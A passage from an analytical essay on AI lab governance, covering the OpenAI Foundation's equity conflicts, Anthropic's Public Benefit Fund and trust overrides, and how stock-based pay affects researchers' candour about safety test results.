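If a safety delay cut the value of a $500 billion company by 10%, the foundation's 26% stake would lose $13 billion, while the old 2% share would have lost $1 billion. At a high enough valuation, though, the nonprofit would have lost more under the cap than with a 26% stake. With OpenAI worth $2 trillion, as in the table, investors would already have reached their limit, so the nonprofit would have borne the whole 10% fall of $200 billion, compared with $52 billion for a 26% stake.

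Taylor defends the stake because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy. A director who cares only about the mission can therefore count the $13 billion loss against a delay, but she has to compare it with the danger. If the delay would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, it is worth $13 billion only if the disaster would do more harm than $1.3 trillion in grants could offset. A severe pandemic might do that much harm, but a theft of customer data would do far less. The director can calculate the financial loss from the company's valuation but can only guess at the probability and the harm, so the financial loss may get more attention than it deserves.

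According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's rule against considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions also applies to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The foundation is itself a stockholder, so on a plain reading the committee should ignore the $13 billion. But a director could describe that money as future grants, which serve the mission, and the rule requires her to consider the mission. The attorneys general could settle this by stating that the committee must also ignore the foundation's own investment losses.

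The loss also matters less if the foundation spends slowly. At $1 billion a year, $140.2 billion in equity would last about 140 years even without growth, and $127.2 billion would last about 127. A loss that would not affect grants for more than a century is a weak reason to release a risky model now. If the foundation spent $10 billion a year, the $13 billion loss would equal more than a year of grants, and Taylor's argument would be stronger.

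American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion. But as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out, the minimum does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity, despite its name. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it kept that status after the restructuring.

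### Selling shares

The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares. If it sold half of its 26%, the same delay would cost it $6.5 billion, and it would still choose the company's board through its Class N shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits that Aguilar and Bracy belong to, also wants the foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble bursts. Selling a tenth of its equity at the value in the tax filing would pay for $1 billion of grants a year for 14 years.

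But if the directors believe that OpenAI will be worth several times more in ten years, selling shares now could cost future grantees far more money than it would protect from a fall in the price. A large sale could also lower the price of the remaining shares, because buyers might think the foundation knew something they didn't. The foundation could find buyers more easily if OpenAI's shares traded publicly. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to go public, but it has not decided when to do so, according to Inside Philanthropy.

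Stock sales also create a timing problem, because the foundation's directors may hear about a bad test result before other investors do. If they sold $5 billion of stock a week before halting a release, the buyers would have good reason to complain. The foundation could avoid most of this problem by fixing its timetable for sales years in advance.

The foundation would also need to deal with the warrant. If it sold all its ordinary shares but kept the warrant, it would gain from a spectacular success and lose little in a collapse, which would give it worse incentives than it has now. It could sell the warrant too, if the contract allows that, or give it up in exchange for a fixed payment.

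### What the foundation has pledged and spent

Until recently OpenAI's nonprofit was a small grant maker. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to its tax filing, and began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million People-First AI Fund for community organisations. The restructuring in October came with a commitment of $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to reduce AI's risks while people benefit from it. OpenAI gave no dates for spending the $25 billion.

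In December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million from the People-First fund to 208 nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) lists technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy among their work. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grant maker, called the grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources. The grants made up nearly all of the roughly $41 million the foundation gave that year, or about 0.02% of its year-end assets.

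In March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant at least $1 billion within a year, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. The approved amount is far more than in 2025, but only 4% of the $25 billion commitment.

The foundation has conflicts of interest when it chooses grants as well as when it oversees models. Not For Private Gain warned that it might avoid technical safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's models, and favour job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. Bracy called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". One early grant is evidence against the worst version of this worry. PICO California, a community organising network that belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, received $450,000 with no special limits on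 its advocacy, and planned to stay in the coalition. But funding a critic of OpenAI's structure harms the company much less than funding a laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in its best-selling model. A separate panel of scientists could choose the AI resilience grants, so that the company's directors would not have to decide whether to fund such research.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

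Anthropic's trust has no endowment, and in October 2026 the company set up a separate fund for giving money away.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. It had contributed the shares by November 19, so stockholders had presumably approved. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, puts the contribution at 846,840,960 Class N shares. They were worth $70.3 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, about half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's equity at the end of 2025.

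Each time Anthropic's share price rises by half, its board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund, but it doesn't have to. The first target is $124.50, which is 40% above the November 20 close of $88.91, as Zinner reported, and the next is $186.75. To meet a target, the stock must close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and its average close over the ten trading days before the contribution must also be above it.

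The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. One possible use is helping workers displaced by AI. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving.

For now, Anthropic's board decides on grants. Once the board approves rules for the fund, four managers will take over: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust. Anthropic said it would publish more about these rules in the coming months.

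Anthropic counts the fund as part of a larger plan to devote about a fifth of its stock to public benefit. The rest depends on the co-founders and on a programme that matches employees' donations with new Class N shares. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but they can withdraw their promises. About half of employees take part in the matching programme, which cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, around 6% of its operating expenses.

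Keeping the fund apart from the trust removes most of the endowment conflict, because the other trustees can judge a delay without worrying that it would reduce grants. Shah will find that harder once he manages the fund. A 10% fall from the offering price would cost the fund $7 billion, and a longer slump could also cost it the first 2% increase, worth up to about $42 billion at the target price and the June 2026 share count. He would still be financially disinterested, but he would share the OpenAI Foundation directors' reason to dislike a costly delay. He also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which could apply for a grant. He could recuse himself from deciding on that grant more easily than from every decision that affects the share price.

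The two Amodeis will have influence over model releases, the fund's grants and the board's votes on adding shares to the fund. A higher share price helps them personally and gives them more to distribute. Separating control from the money protects the trust's judgment, but it doesn't reduce the executives' own interest in releasing a model on time. The trust's directors can at least vote against adding shares to the fund. Anthropic could also replace Shah with someone from outside the trust before the managers take over, so that no trustee would be responsible for the fund's wealth.

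## Researchers' pay and its separation from what they produce

Anthropic's trustees receive a flat fee, but they rely on test results from researchers who own stock in the company. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee likewise relies on test results from researchers who own stock in OpenAI. Stock is a form of output-linked pay, which rises with the measured results, sales or market value of what a researcher helps to make. A lab with a public mission might prefer to pay researchers the same amount regardless of what their work earns.

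Flat pay makes it easier to be candid about bad results. Suppose the researcher who found the worrying cyberattack result will receive $200,000 if the model launches this quarter. She has to decide how many more runs to examine, whether the result looks like a fluke, and how prominently to report it. Her managers can't easily check any of these judgements. Even if she never lies, the bonus could lead her to stop looking a day earlier.

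Separating researchers' pay from what they produce also makes it easier for them to ask for a delay. If everyone on the team has a bonus that depends on the launch, a researcher who wants three more months is asking her colleagues to give up money too.

Some of the most useful safety work is hard to measure. A lab can track a model's benchmark scores and sales, but it can't count the attacks that this work prevented or the flaws that another week of testing would have found. If the lab bases pay on what it can measure, researchers have a reason to neglect this work.

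A researcher on a fixed salary still has reasons to care about success. She may want a promotion or to beat a rival, and she will want the lab to earn enough to keep paying her.

### From flat salaries to launch bonuses

The table lists five ways to pay a researcher, from the strongest separation between pay and output to the weakest. In all but the first, she holds something worth $1 million on top of her salary. The three-month delay lowers the company's value by 10%, and the value recovers within two years.

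| Type of pay | What the delay costs her |
|---|---|
| Flat salary | Nothing, as long as the lab can pay it |
| Capped share of profits | Nothing if profits will exceed the cap anyway, otherwise up to $100,000 |
| Stock she can't sell for ten years | Nothing, because the price recovers first |
| Ordinary stock | $100,000 if she sells soon |
| Bonus for launching on time | The whole $1 million |

This order can change as profits grow. A capped profit share works much like ordinary stock while profits are far below the cap. Once profits are well above it, the holder gains nothing from further growth but could still lose from a disaster, so she has a reason to be careful.

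Stock with a ten-year wait may also give researchers more reason to report problems than a flat salary does. If a hidden flaw causes a scandal in year six, a researcher who kept quiet about it loses money along with the other stockholders. But the share price reflects harm to the company, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and leaves out most harm to other people.

### Holmström and Milgrom's argument

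In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Earlier economic models mostly treated a job as a single task, so more reward for results meant more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom looked at jobs with several tasks that compete for a worker's attention.

One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her rating.

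Their formal argument uses the example of a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful about detail, and a job done without any care is worthless to her. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra reward and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care. If the homeowner pays a fixed fee, she can ask for a sensible mix of the two, and he has no reason to refuse.

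If a client pays a contractor even a small bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed, and the job is worthless. If she penalized speed, he would ignore the deadline. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor is willing to take financial risks. Earlier theories had attributed weak incentives to workers' dislike of risk.

An employer can encourage a task it can't measure by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. It can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other, and offer strong incentives only in the first.

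Some industries fit this theory. Makers of electronic components were more likely to employ their own salespeople than to use independent agents on commission where they found individual sales hard to measure. This is evidence of what companies chose, which is weaker than a comparison of how well the two arrangements worked.

### A researcher with two tasks

The same idea applies to an AI researcher who divides her effort between capability work, which the lab measures, and safety checking, which it doesn't. Call the amounts *t*₁ and *t*₂. Her salary is *s*, and she receives a bonus of *b* for each unit of capability work. She chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

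*s* + (3 + *b*)*t*₁ + 3 ln(*t*₂) − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)²/2.

The 3 in the second term is the satisfaction she gets from each unit of capability work without any bonus. The third term represents how much she cares about safety checking for its own sake. The logarithm, ln, makes each further unit of checking less satisfying than the one before, as might happen if the first few checks found most of the problems. The last term is the burden of her effort. It depends on her total effort across both tasks, so extra work on either one makes the other more tiring.

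At any point, one more unit of effort costs her *t*₁ + *t*₂. She keeps adding capability work until that cost equals the reward of 3 + *b*, so her total effort is 3 + *b*. One more unit of checking is worth 3/*t*₂ to her, and she keeps adding it until that equals the same cost. This gives

*t*₂ = 3/(3 + *b*) and *t*₁ = 3 + *b* − *t*₂.

With no bonus, *t*₁ = 2 and *t*₂ = 1. With a bonus of 3, *t*₁ = 5.5 and *t*₂ = 0.5. The bonus doubles her total work but halves her checking, so checking per unit of capability work falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. The salary *s* appears in neither formula, so a higher salary without a bonus would not change how she divides her time.

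The model doesn't specify what the lab wants, and whether the bonus is a mistake depends on that. If the lab valued the work at *t*₁ × *t*₂, the bonus would raise the value from 2 to 2.75. If checking mattered more and the value were *t*₁ × *t*₂², the bonus would lower it from 2 to about 1.4. A lab that sells a harmless product may be right to pay the bonus.

Splitting the work helps in this example. A salaried researcher who did only the checking would do √3 (about 1.73) units. The table compares teams of two.

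| Team | Capability work | Safety checking |
|---|---|---|
| Both do both tasks, no bonus | 4 | 2 |
| Both do both tasks, bonus of 3 | 11 | 1 |
| One builds with a bonus of 3, one checks for a salary | 6 | 1.73 |

The specialists do 50% more capability work than the pair with no bonus, and almost as much checking. In a real lab, though, the checker needs the builder's help to understand the model, and the builder loses money whenever he stops to help.

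The model has other limits. Its numbers are invented, and in it the lab measures capability work perfectly and the two tasks always compete. In practice, careful checking sometimes makes an AI model better and easier to sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two tasks make each other easier, the case for rewarding the measured one is stronger. The model also leaves out the possibility that the researcher fakes her results, as the teacher in South Carolina did.

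Stock changes a researcher's daily incentives much less than *b* = 3 does. Suppose she owns $10 million of stock in a company worth $1 trillion, or 0.001% of it. If her work adds $100 million to the company's value, her shares gain $1,000. But if she reports a problem that delays a major model and the share price falls by 10%, she loses $1 million. Stock therefore gives her little reason to skip ordinary checks, but a strong reason to hope that the most serious results are flukes.

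### Studies of research incentives

No one has run experiments on pay at AI labs, but economists have studied incentives for scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists, usually for five years, and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding to wind down. The National Institutes of Health typically fund a specific project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

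The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The economists started with a comparison group of 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended mainly on other grants, especially from the NIH. They gave more weight to those who had most resembled the HHMI group before the appointments, and also compared each scientist's work before and after the appointments.

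The economists' preferred estimates are that HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. They seem to have taken more risks, as the economists expected of people who could fail without serious consequences.

HHMI did not appoint scientists at random, and it may have been good at spotting those who were about to do their best work. It also gave them generous budgets, and its prestige may have attracted citations. The extra failures are some evidence against the idea that HHMI picked rising stars, who should have had fewer of them.

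HHMI's funding paid for research, and its second review depended much more on results than the first, so it isn't an example of flat pay either. The HHMI example supports giving researchers long appointments and tolerating failure, then judging their work seriously. An AI lab could promise a safety researcher several years on a question and then judge her on her best few results, including any that embarrassed the company. Five years would be a long commitment for Anthropic, which was only five years old in 2026.

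Citations measure influence, and a scientist can be influential without being candid about bad results. Freedom to explore could also lead to more breakthroughs in AI capabilities, which a lab worried about moving too fast might not want.

Performance pay has worked well where employers can measure nearly everything that matters. In a 2000 study, the economist Edward Lazear followed workers at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, as it switched from hourly wages to payment for each windshield. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from the company attracting and keeping faster workers. The company could trace a badly fitted windshield to the installer and make him redo it. A missed danger in an AI model is harder to trace to one researcher, and the mistake may be irreversible.

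A closer comparison is Lerner and Wulf's 2007 study of the heads of corporate research laboratories, which Azoulay and colleagues describe. Laboratories whose heads had more deferred pay produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives were unrelated to innovation. Better laboratories may offer better long-term packages, but the result fits the case for stock that pays out only after a long wait and does not support launch bonuses.

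### OpenAI's move from salaries to stock

At first, OpenAI paid its researchers salaries because it was a nonprofit and had no shares to give. The New York Times reported in 2018 that OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 listed more than $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, and more than $800,000 for another researcher, Ian Goodfellow. OpenAI had recruited both from Google.

OpenAI at first paid its researchers flat salaries. When it set up its for-profit business in 2019, it began giving employees profit participation units, which were claims on future profits with a cap on how much each could earn. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced capped interests with ordinary shares, which have no cap.

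OpenAI employees could also sell some of their shares before the company went public. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. More than 600 people took part, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. OpenAI had raised the limit on each person's sales from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people reached it. Together, those 75 would have sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total.

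By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was buying employees' shares itself. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) puts the purchase at about $7 billion, at a company value of $852 billion. Before that, OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion, according to an article in The Information cited in Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

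Selling shares separates a researcher's wealth from her work. Someone who has sold $30 million of stock can report a dangerous flaw without risking that money, and can afford to resign. But a planned sale gives her a reason to hold back bad news until it is over. If she expects to sell $10 million of stock in October and a delay announced in September would lower the price by 10%, waiting a month to raise the problem would save her $1 million. Frequent small sales would create less pressure to wait than one large sale a year.

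### The 2024 exit agreements

Stock can also give a company power over former employees. Shares usually vest over several years, meaning that employees earn the right to keep them by staying. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report appeared, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

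The threat may have worked without OpenAI carrying it out. A former employee who stayed silent to protect her equity would have left no record of what she wanted to say. Reporters also found that OpenAI could decide who took part in its share sales. Equity isn't worth much to a critic who needs the company's permission to sell it, even if she legally owns it.

A company has no similar control over salary it has already paid. If it dismissed a salaried researcher, she would lose only future pay, while a colleague with stock would usually also lose any that hadn't vested. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, their former colleagues had to consider the possible loss of unvested stock as well as their jobs.

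### Anthropic's stock and donations

Anthropic's employees hold ordinary economic shares as well as Class E shares, which give them limited votes. Wilson reports that the company ran its first buyback in May 2025, when investors valued it at $58 billion. It arranged another sale early in 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion. Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, but employees sold less. 金融界 reports that this may be because some employees expected a better price after the company went public.

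Anthropic's November 2026 listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Most holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, though the ban could end sooner, once the company reports results for the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic's researchers will know roughly when they can first sell, and a bad test result that spring could lower the price they get.

Anthropic also matches employees' pledges of stock to encourage them to give it away. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), it adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would add about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95.

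A pledge reduces the employee's own stake in the share price, but the match increases the stake of the causes she supports. Suppose a long-serving researcher owns $10 million of stock and pledges half. The company adds $15 million of stock, so she keeps $5 million and her charities get $20 million. If a delay lowers the price by 10%, she loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, but the charities lose $2 million. If she cares about their money as much as her own, the programme makes the delay two and a half times as costly to her.

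She can limit this by giving early and asking the charity to sell the stock. A donor-advised fund is an account that can sell the stock and hold the cash until she recommends a charity. But these funds have no minimum yearly payout, and Canelakes notes that the money may take a long time to reach working charities.

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, but they can revoke the pledge. If they keep it, they will still have shares worth about $28 billion at that price, or $4 billion each, and a 10% fall would cost each of them about $400 million. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, adds that they could give through their own private foundations and keep control of how the money is spent.

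The pledge leaves the founders more exposed to the share price than a sale would. They face the longest ban on selling, up to a year from the prospectus, although they can sell part of their holdings after about six months.

### Can a lab with flat salaries keep its researchers?

The main objection to flat pay is that rivals will hire researchers away, and OpenAI's history supports this. Its researchers were well paid and its mission was famous, but within four years the company still decided it needed to offer them a share of the profits. Employees' equity may also have strengthened the 2023 staff revolt, which took place while a large share sale was pending.

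The sums have grown since then. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock pay for that year at about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees.

Nonprofit labs can't match the shares that OpenAI gives its employees. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop safer AI, has no shares to give its researchers. It started with about $30 million in donations for the whole organisation, the same amount that a single OpenAI employee could sell in shares that October. The Allen Institute for AI, a larger nonprofit in Seattle, also has no stock of its own to offer. These labs can hire people who want to publish openly or who don't want to work for a company, but probably not hundreds of people with offers from OpenAI.

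Retention figures are less discouraging. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta kept the smallest share, though it could afford to pay as much as anyone. SignalFire published these figures before Meta made its largest offers, so they don't show how people responded to those offers.

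Dario Amodei said in a 2025 interview that Anthropic had refused to match Meta's offers to particular people, because it pays everyone at the same level the same, and that many employees had turned Meta down. This is encouraging for a lab that doesn't want researchers bargaining over the value of their latest result. But the people who stayed owned stock in a company whose valuation rose about 26-fold between May 2025 and November 2026. They may have stayed for the mission, but staying was also very profitable. These figures can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had paid only salaries.

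A lab can pay researchers well without bonuses. In the model above, a rival that offered the same salary plus a bonus of 3 would make the researcher better off by about 11.4, after subtracting the cost of her extra effort. A lab with no bonus could keep her by raising her salary by that amount. The raise would be less than the 16.5 the rival would pay her in bonuses, because she would be working half as hard. The lab would get less capability work and twice as much checking.

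Replacing stock pay with cash would be difficult to fund. OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 came to about $6 billion, nearly half of its revenue that year. Giving away those shares was much easier than paying the same amount in salaries would have been. Anthropic was in a stronger position in late 2026. Paying 4,000 people an extra $1.5 million a year each in cash would cost it $1.5 billion a quarter. That is about 9% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but about four-fifths of its adjusted operating profit for that quarter.

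A lab could start by paying its safety staff, whose candour matters most, in cash instead of stock. At OpenAI, replacing $1.5 million of stock a year for each of its 200 or so safety staff would cost $300 million, about 4% of what the company spent on employees' shares in the summer of 2026. These staff would also need to sell the stock they already own, or the conflict of interest would remain. The people who build and sell the models would still receive stock. This split would follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measured work from unmeasured work.

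If the lab's share price tripled, safety researchers whose pay was not tied to it would see equally skilled colleagues become much richer, and the best safety researchers might move to the lab's own capability teams. The lab could raise safety researchers' salaries to keep up, but their pay would then follow the share price again.

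## How a controlling body loses its power

Employees who own stock lose money when a controlling body delays a model. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and defeated the board that controlled their company. A controlling body can also lose its power in a shareholder vote or give it up in a negotiation.

### Overriding Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to override the trust from the start. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajorities grow as the trust gains board seats. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement called this power a failsafe against the trustees. Because the trustees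 choose their own successors, stockholders would otherwise have little protection from a trust that became reckless or incompetent.

Under the charter Anthropic had in 2024, the threshold for changing the trust's rights rose to 85% of the voting stock. An amendment also needed support from three-quarters of the directors, or four of the five on the board at the time. Once the trust had elected three directors, it could expect to block any change to the charter.

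Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards the 85% supermajority. If 300 of a company's 1,000 shares carry no vote, 85% of the remaining 700 is 595 shares, and holders of 106 voting shares can block an override. Denying votes to the biggest investors kept them from abolishing the trust, but it also let owners of a smaller part of the company do so.

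Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before stock with half or more of the voting power changed hands. That is enough time to call an emergency meeting of trustees, but probably not to find and appoint new directors.

The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 did not let stockholders override the trust. Loops found only a clause that allowed the trust's Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shares consented. Loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic did not publish until later in October.

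It matters which document contains the override. By default, Delaware law requires a company's board to propose a charter amendment and a majority of the stockholders' votes to approve it. If the amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class must also approve it separately. The trust could therefore block an amendment that took away Class T's right to elect directors, either through the board, where it elects the majority, or in the class vote, as the only holder of Class T. The amendment would also have to pass the general vote, which the founders control.

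A trust agreement, by contrast, binds the trustees. If the agreement lets stockholders rewrite or end the trust, the stockholders can change who holds the Class T share, or what the trustees may do with it, without amending the charter. The trust could not prevent this through its majority on the board.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that employees can vote on overriding the trust. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is consistent with his reading but does not prove it. The founders' share carries 50.1% of every general vote, so employees' votes could not change the result. Anthropic must have created the employees' Class E shares for some other kind of decision. The cover page mentions "limited matters", which could include overriding the trust, but it doesn't name that power or give a percentage.

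By contrast, Stokel-Walker, writing about the prospectus, called changes to the structure "wickedly tricky" because they need substantial agreement from several parties. The two accounts are compatible if the founders and employees are the parties who have to agree. A change would still need a large majority among thousands of employees, which is hard to get on a divisive question but easy when nearly everyone is angry.

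If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can remove the trust's power have changed. In 2024 an override needed votes from nearly all the voting investors, but now it would need votes from the employees who build and sell the models. They know far more than outside investors about whether the trustees are making a mistake, but they also have more to lose from a delay because stock makes up much of their wealth. In the example of the worrying cyberattack result, employees who would lose money from a three-month delay could vote to remove the power of the trustees who had pushed for it.

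Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. This keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's future. It also excludes some of the company's best-informed critics, since a researcher who leaves because she thinks Anthropic has become careless will often join another AI company.

Trustees may take a possible vote to overrule them into account even if no vote is ever held. If they expect employees to support a four-week delay but revolt against a three-month one, they may ask for only four weeks, and the public would see a trust that had never been overruled.

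A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 defends the override, arguing that Anthropic has a better structure than OpenAI because a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. The trustees have no money at stake and could do great damage through bad judgement, so somebody should be able to stop them. I find this convincing only if the threshold is high enough that a costly but sensible delay would not trigger the override. A threshold of 85% of outside investors would probably be high enough, but a vote in which the founders already agree and need to persuade only their own staff might not be.

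### When the founders' share lapses

Founder LLC's Class F share lapses only after at least five of the seven co-founders leave the LLC. Class A holders can then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose.

The staggered three-year terms that KSL described also begin then. With seven seats, the three groups will probably have two, two and three directors, with one group elected each year.

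Suppose a hostile investor buys most of the Class A stock, and one of the three seats that Class A holders elect comes up for election each year. The investor would need three annual elections to fill all three seats, and the trust's four directors would still outnumber the investor's three. The investor also could not speed this up by dismissing directors without cause, because Delaware law protects directors on a staggered board from such removal unless the charter provides otherwise.

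A staggered board also protects directors who deserve to lose their seats. Most large American companies have moved to annual elections for this reason, as KSL noted.

The lapse would strengthen the trust because the founders could no longer join with employees to overrule the trustees. But the trustees would also lose the founders as an ally against outside investors. If the trustees and founders agree that a model is too dangerous, the founders' 50.1% keeps outside investors from winning any general vote against them. After the lapse, those investors would control the general vote. If Amazon and Google sold their combined 28% of the company to unaffiliated buyers, those shares would also gain votes. The trust's safety would then depend on whose votes count towards an override.

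Anthropic has also planned for the trust's Class T share to be eliminated, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. That is much weaker protection than the trust, because the new holder would choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

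### Changing the OpenAI Foundation's rights

No one has a known right to override the OpenAI Foundation. Its Class N shares let it elect every director of OpenAI Group, and stockholders could vote on a charter amendment only if those directors proposed it. Under Delaware's default rule, the foundation would also have a separate vote on any amendment that weakened Class N, so it could block one even if Microsoft and all the other investors supported it.

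OpenAI's foundation can give its power away. Nine of the eleven people who would make that decision are also directors of the company, and investors who want more influence have to persuade those nine rather than defeat them in an election. The foundation's control is also part of OpenAI's settlement with two state attorneys general, so the directors could not simply ignore the states.

OpenAI is most likely to ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement when it is planning a stock market listing. One critic of the structure told Fortune that it "wouldn't surprise" him if the company did so after struggling to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. Anthropic's listing is some evidence against this worry. Investors bought about $81 billion of its Class A stock, not counting the extra shares the underwriters took, even though they could not elect any directors as long as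 the founders agreed.

### OpenAI's plan to give up nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit had already agreed to give up control once. On December 27, 2024, the company announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a price set with the help of independent financial advisers, hire its own staff, and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

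OpenAI said it needed to restructure because investors putting in this much capital needed conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". Investors who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

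None of these investors could outvote the nonprofit, but they made $20 billion depend on its giving up control. Its directors had to decide whether the mission could do without the money. A director could sincerely think that OpenAI would fall behind without it, and that a rich charity would do more good than a board in charge of a failing company. A rule requiring the directors' consent to any change in structure gives no protection if the directors believe this.

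In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board unanimously rejected the offer, but the bid made it harder to transfer control at a low price, because the directors would have had to explain why they were accepting less from the company's own investors.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the chair, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The October 2025 settlement followed the same outline.

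| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board governs it | The new PBC runs itself | The foundation elects and removes the PBC's directors |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | All profits above investors' caps | Ordinary shares | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
| The nonprofit's work | Overseeing the business, with few grants | Charity | Overseeing the business and charity |

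Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants, with little meaningful control over the business. Under the old structure, though, the nonprofit's board governed the business directly and owed its loyalty to the mission alone. The foundation now has to act through directors of a company in which investors have a recognised interest, although the settlement requires those directors to put the mission first on safety.

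The episode also shows how much an announcement's wording can hide. The statement "the nonprofit stays in control" was true in May 2025, but investors also got the uncapped shares they wanted, and SoftBank went ahead with its full investment. The investors had asked for a simpler structure, but they seem to have needed the profit cap removed.

### DeepMind and xAI

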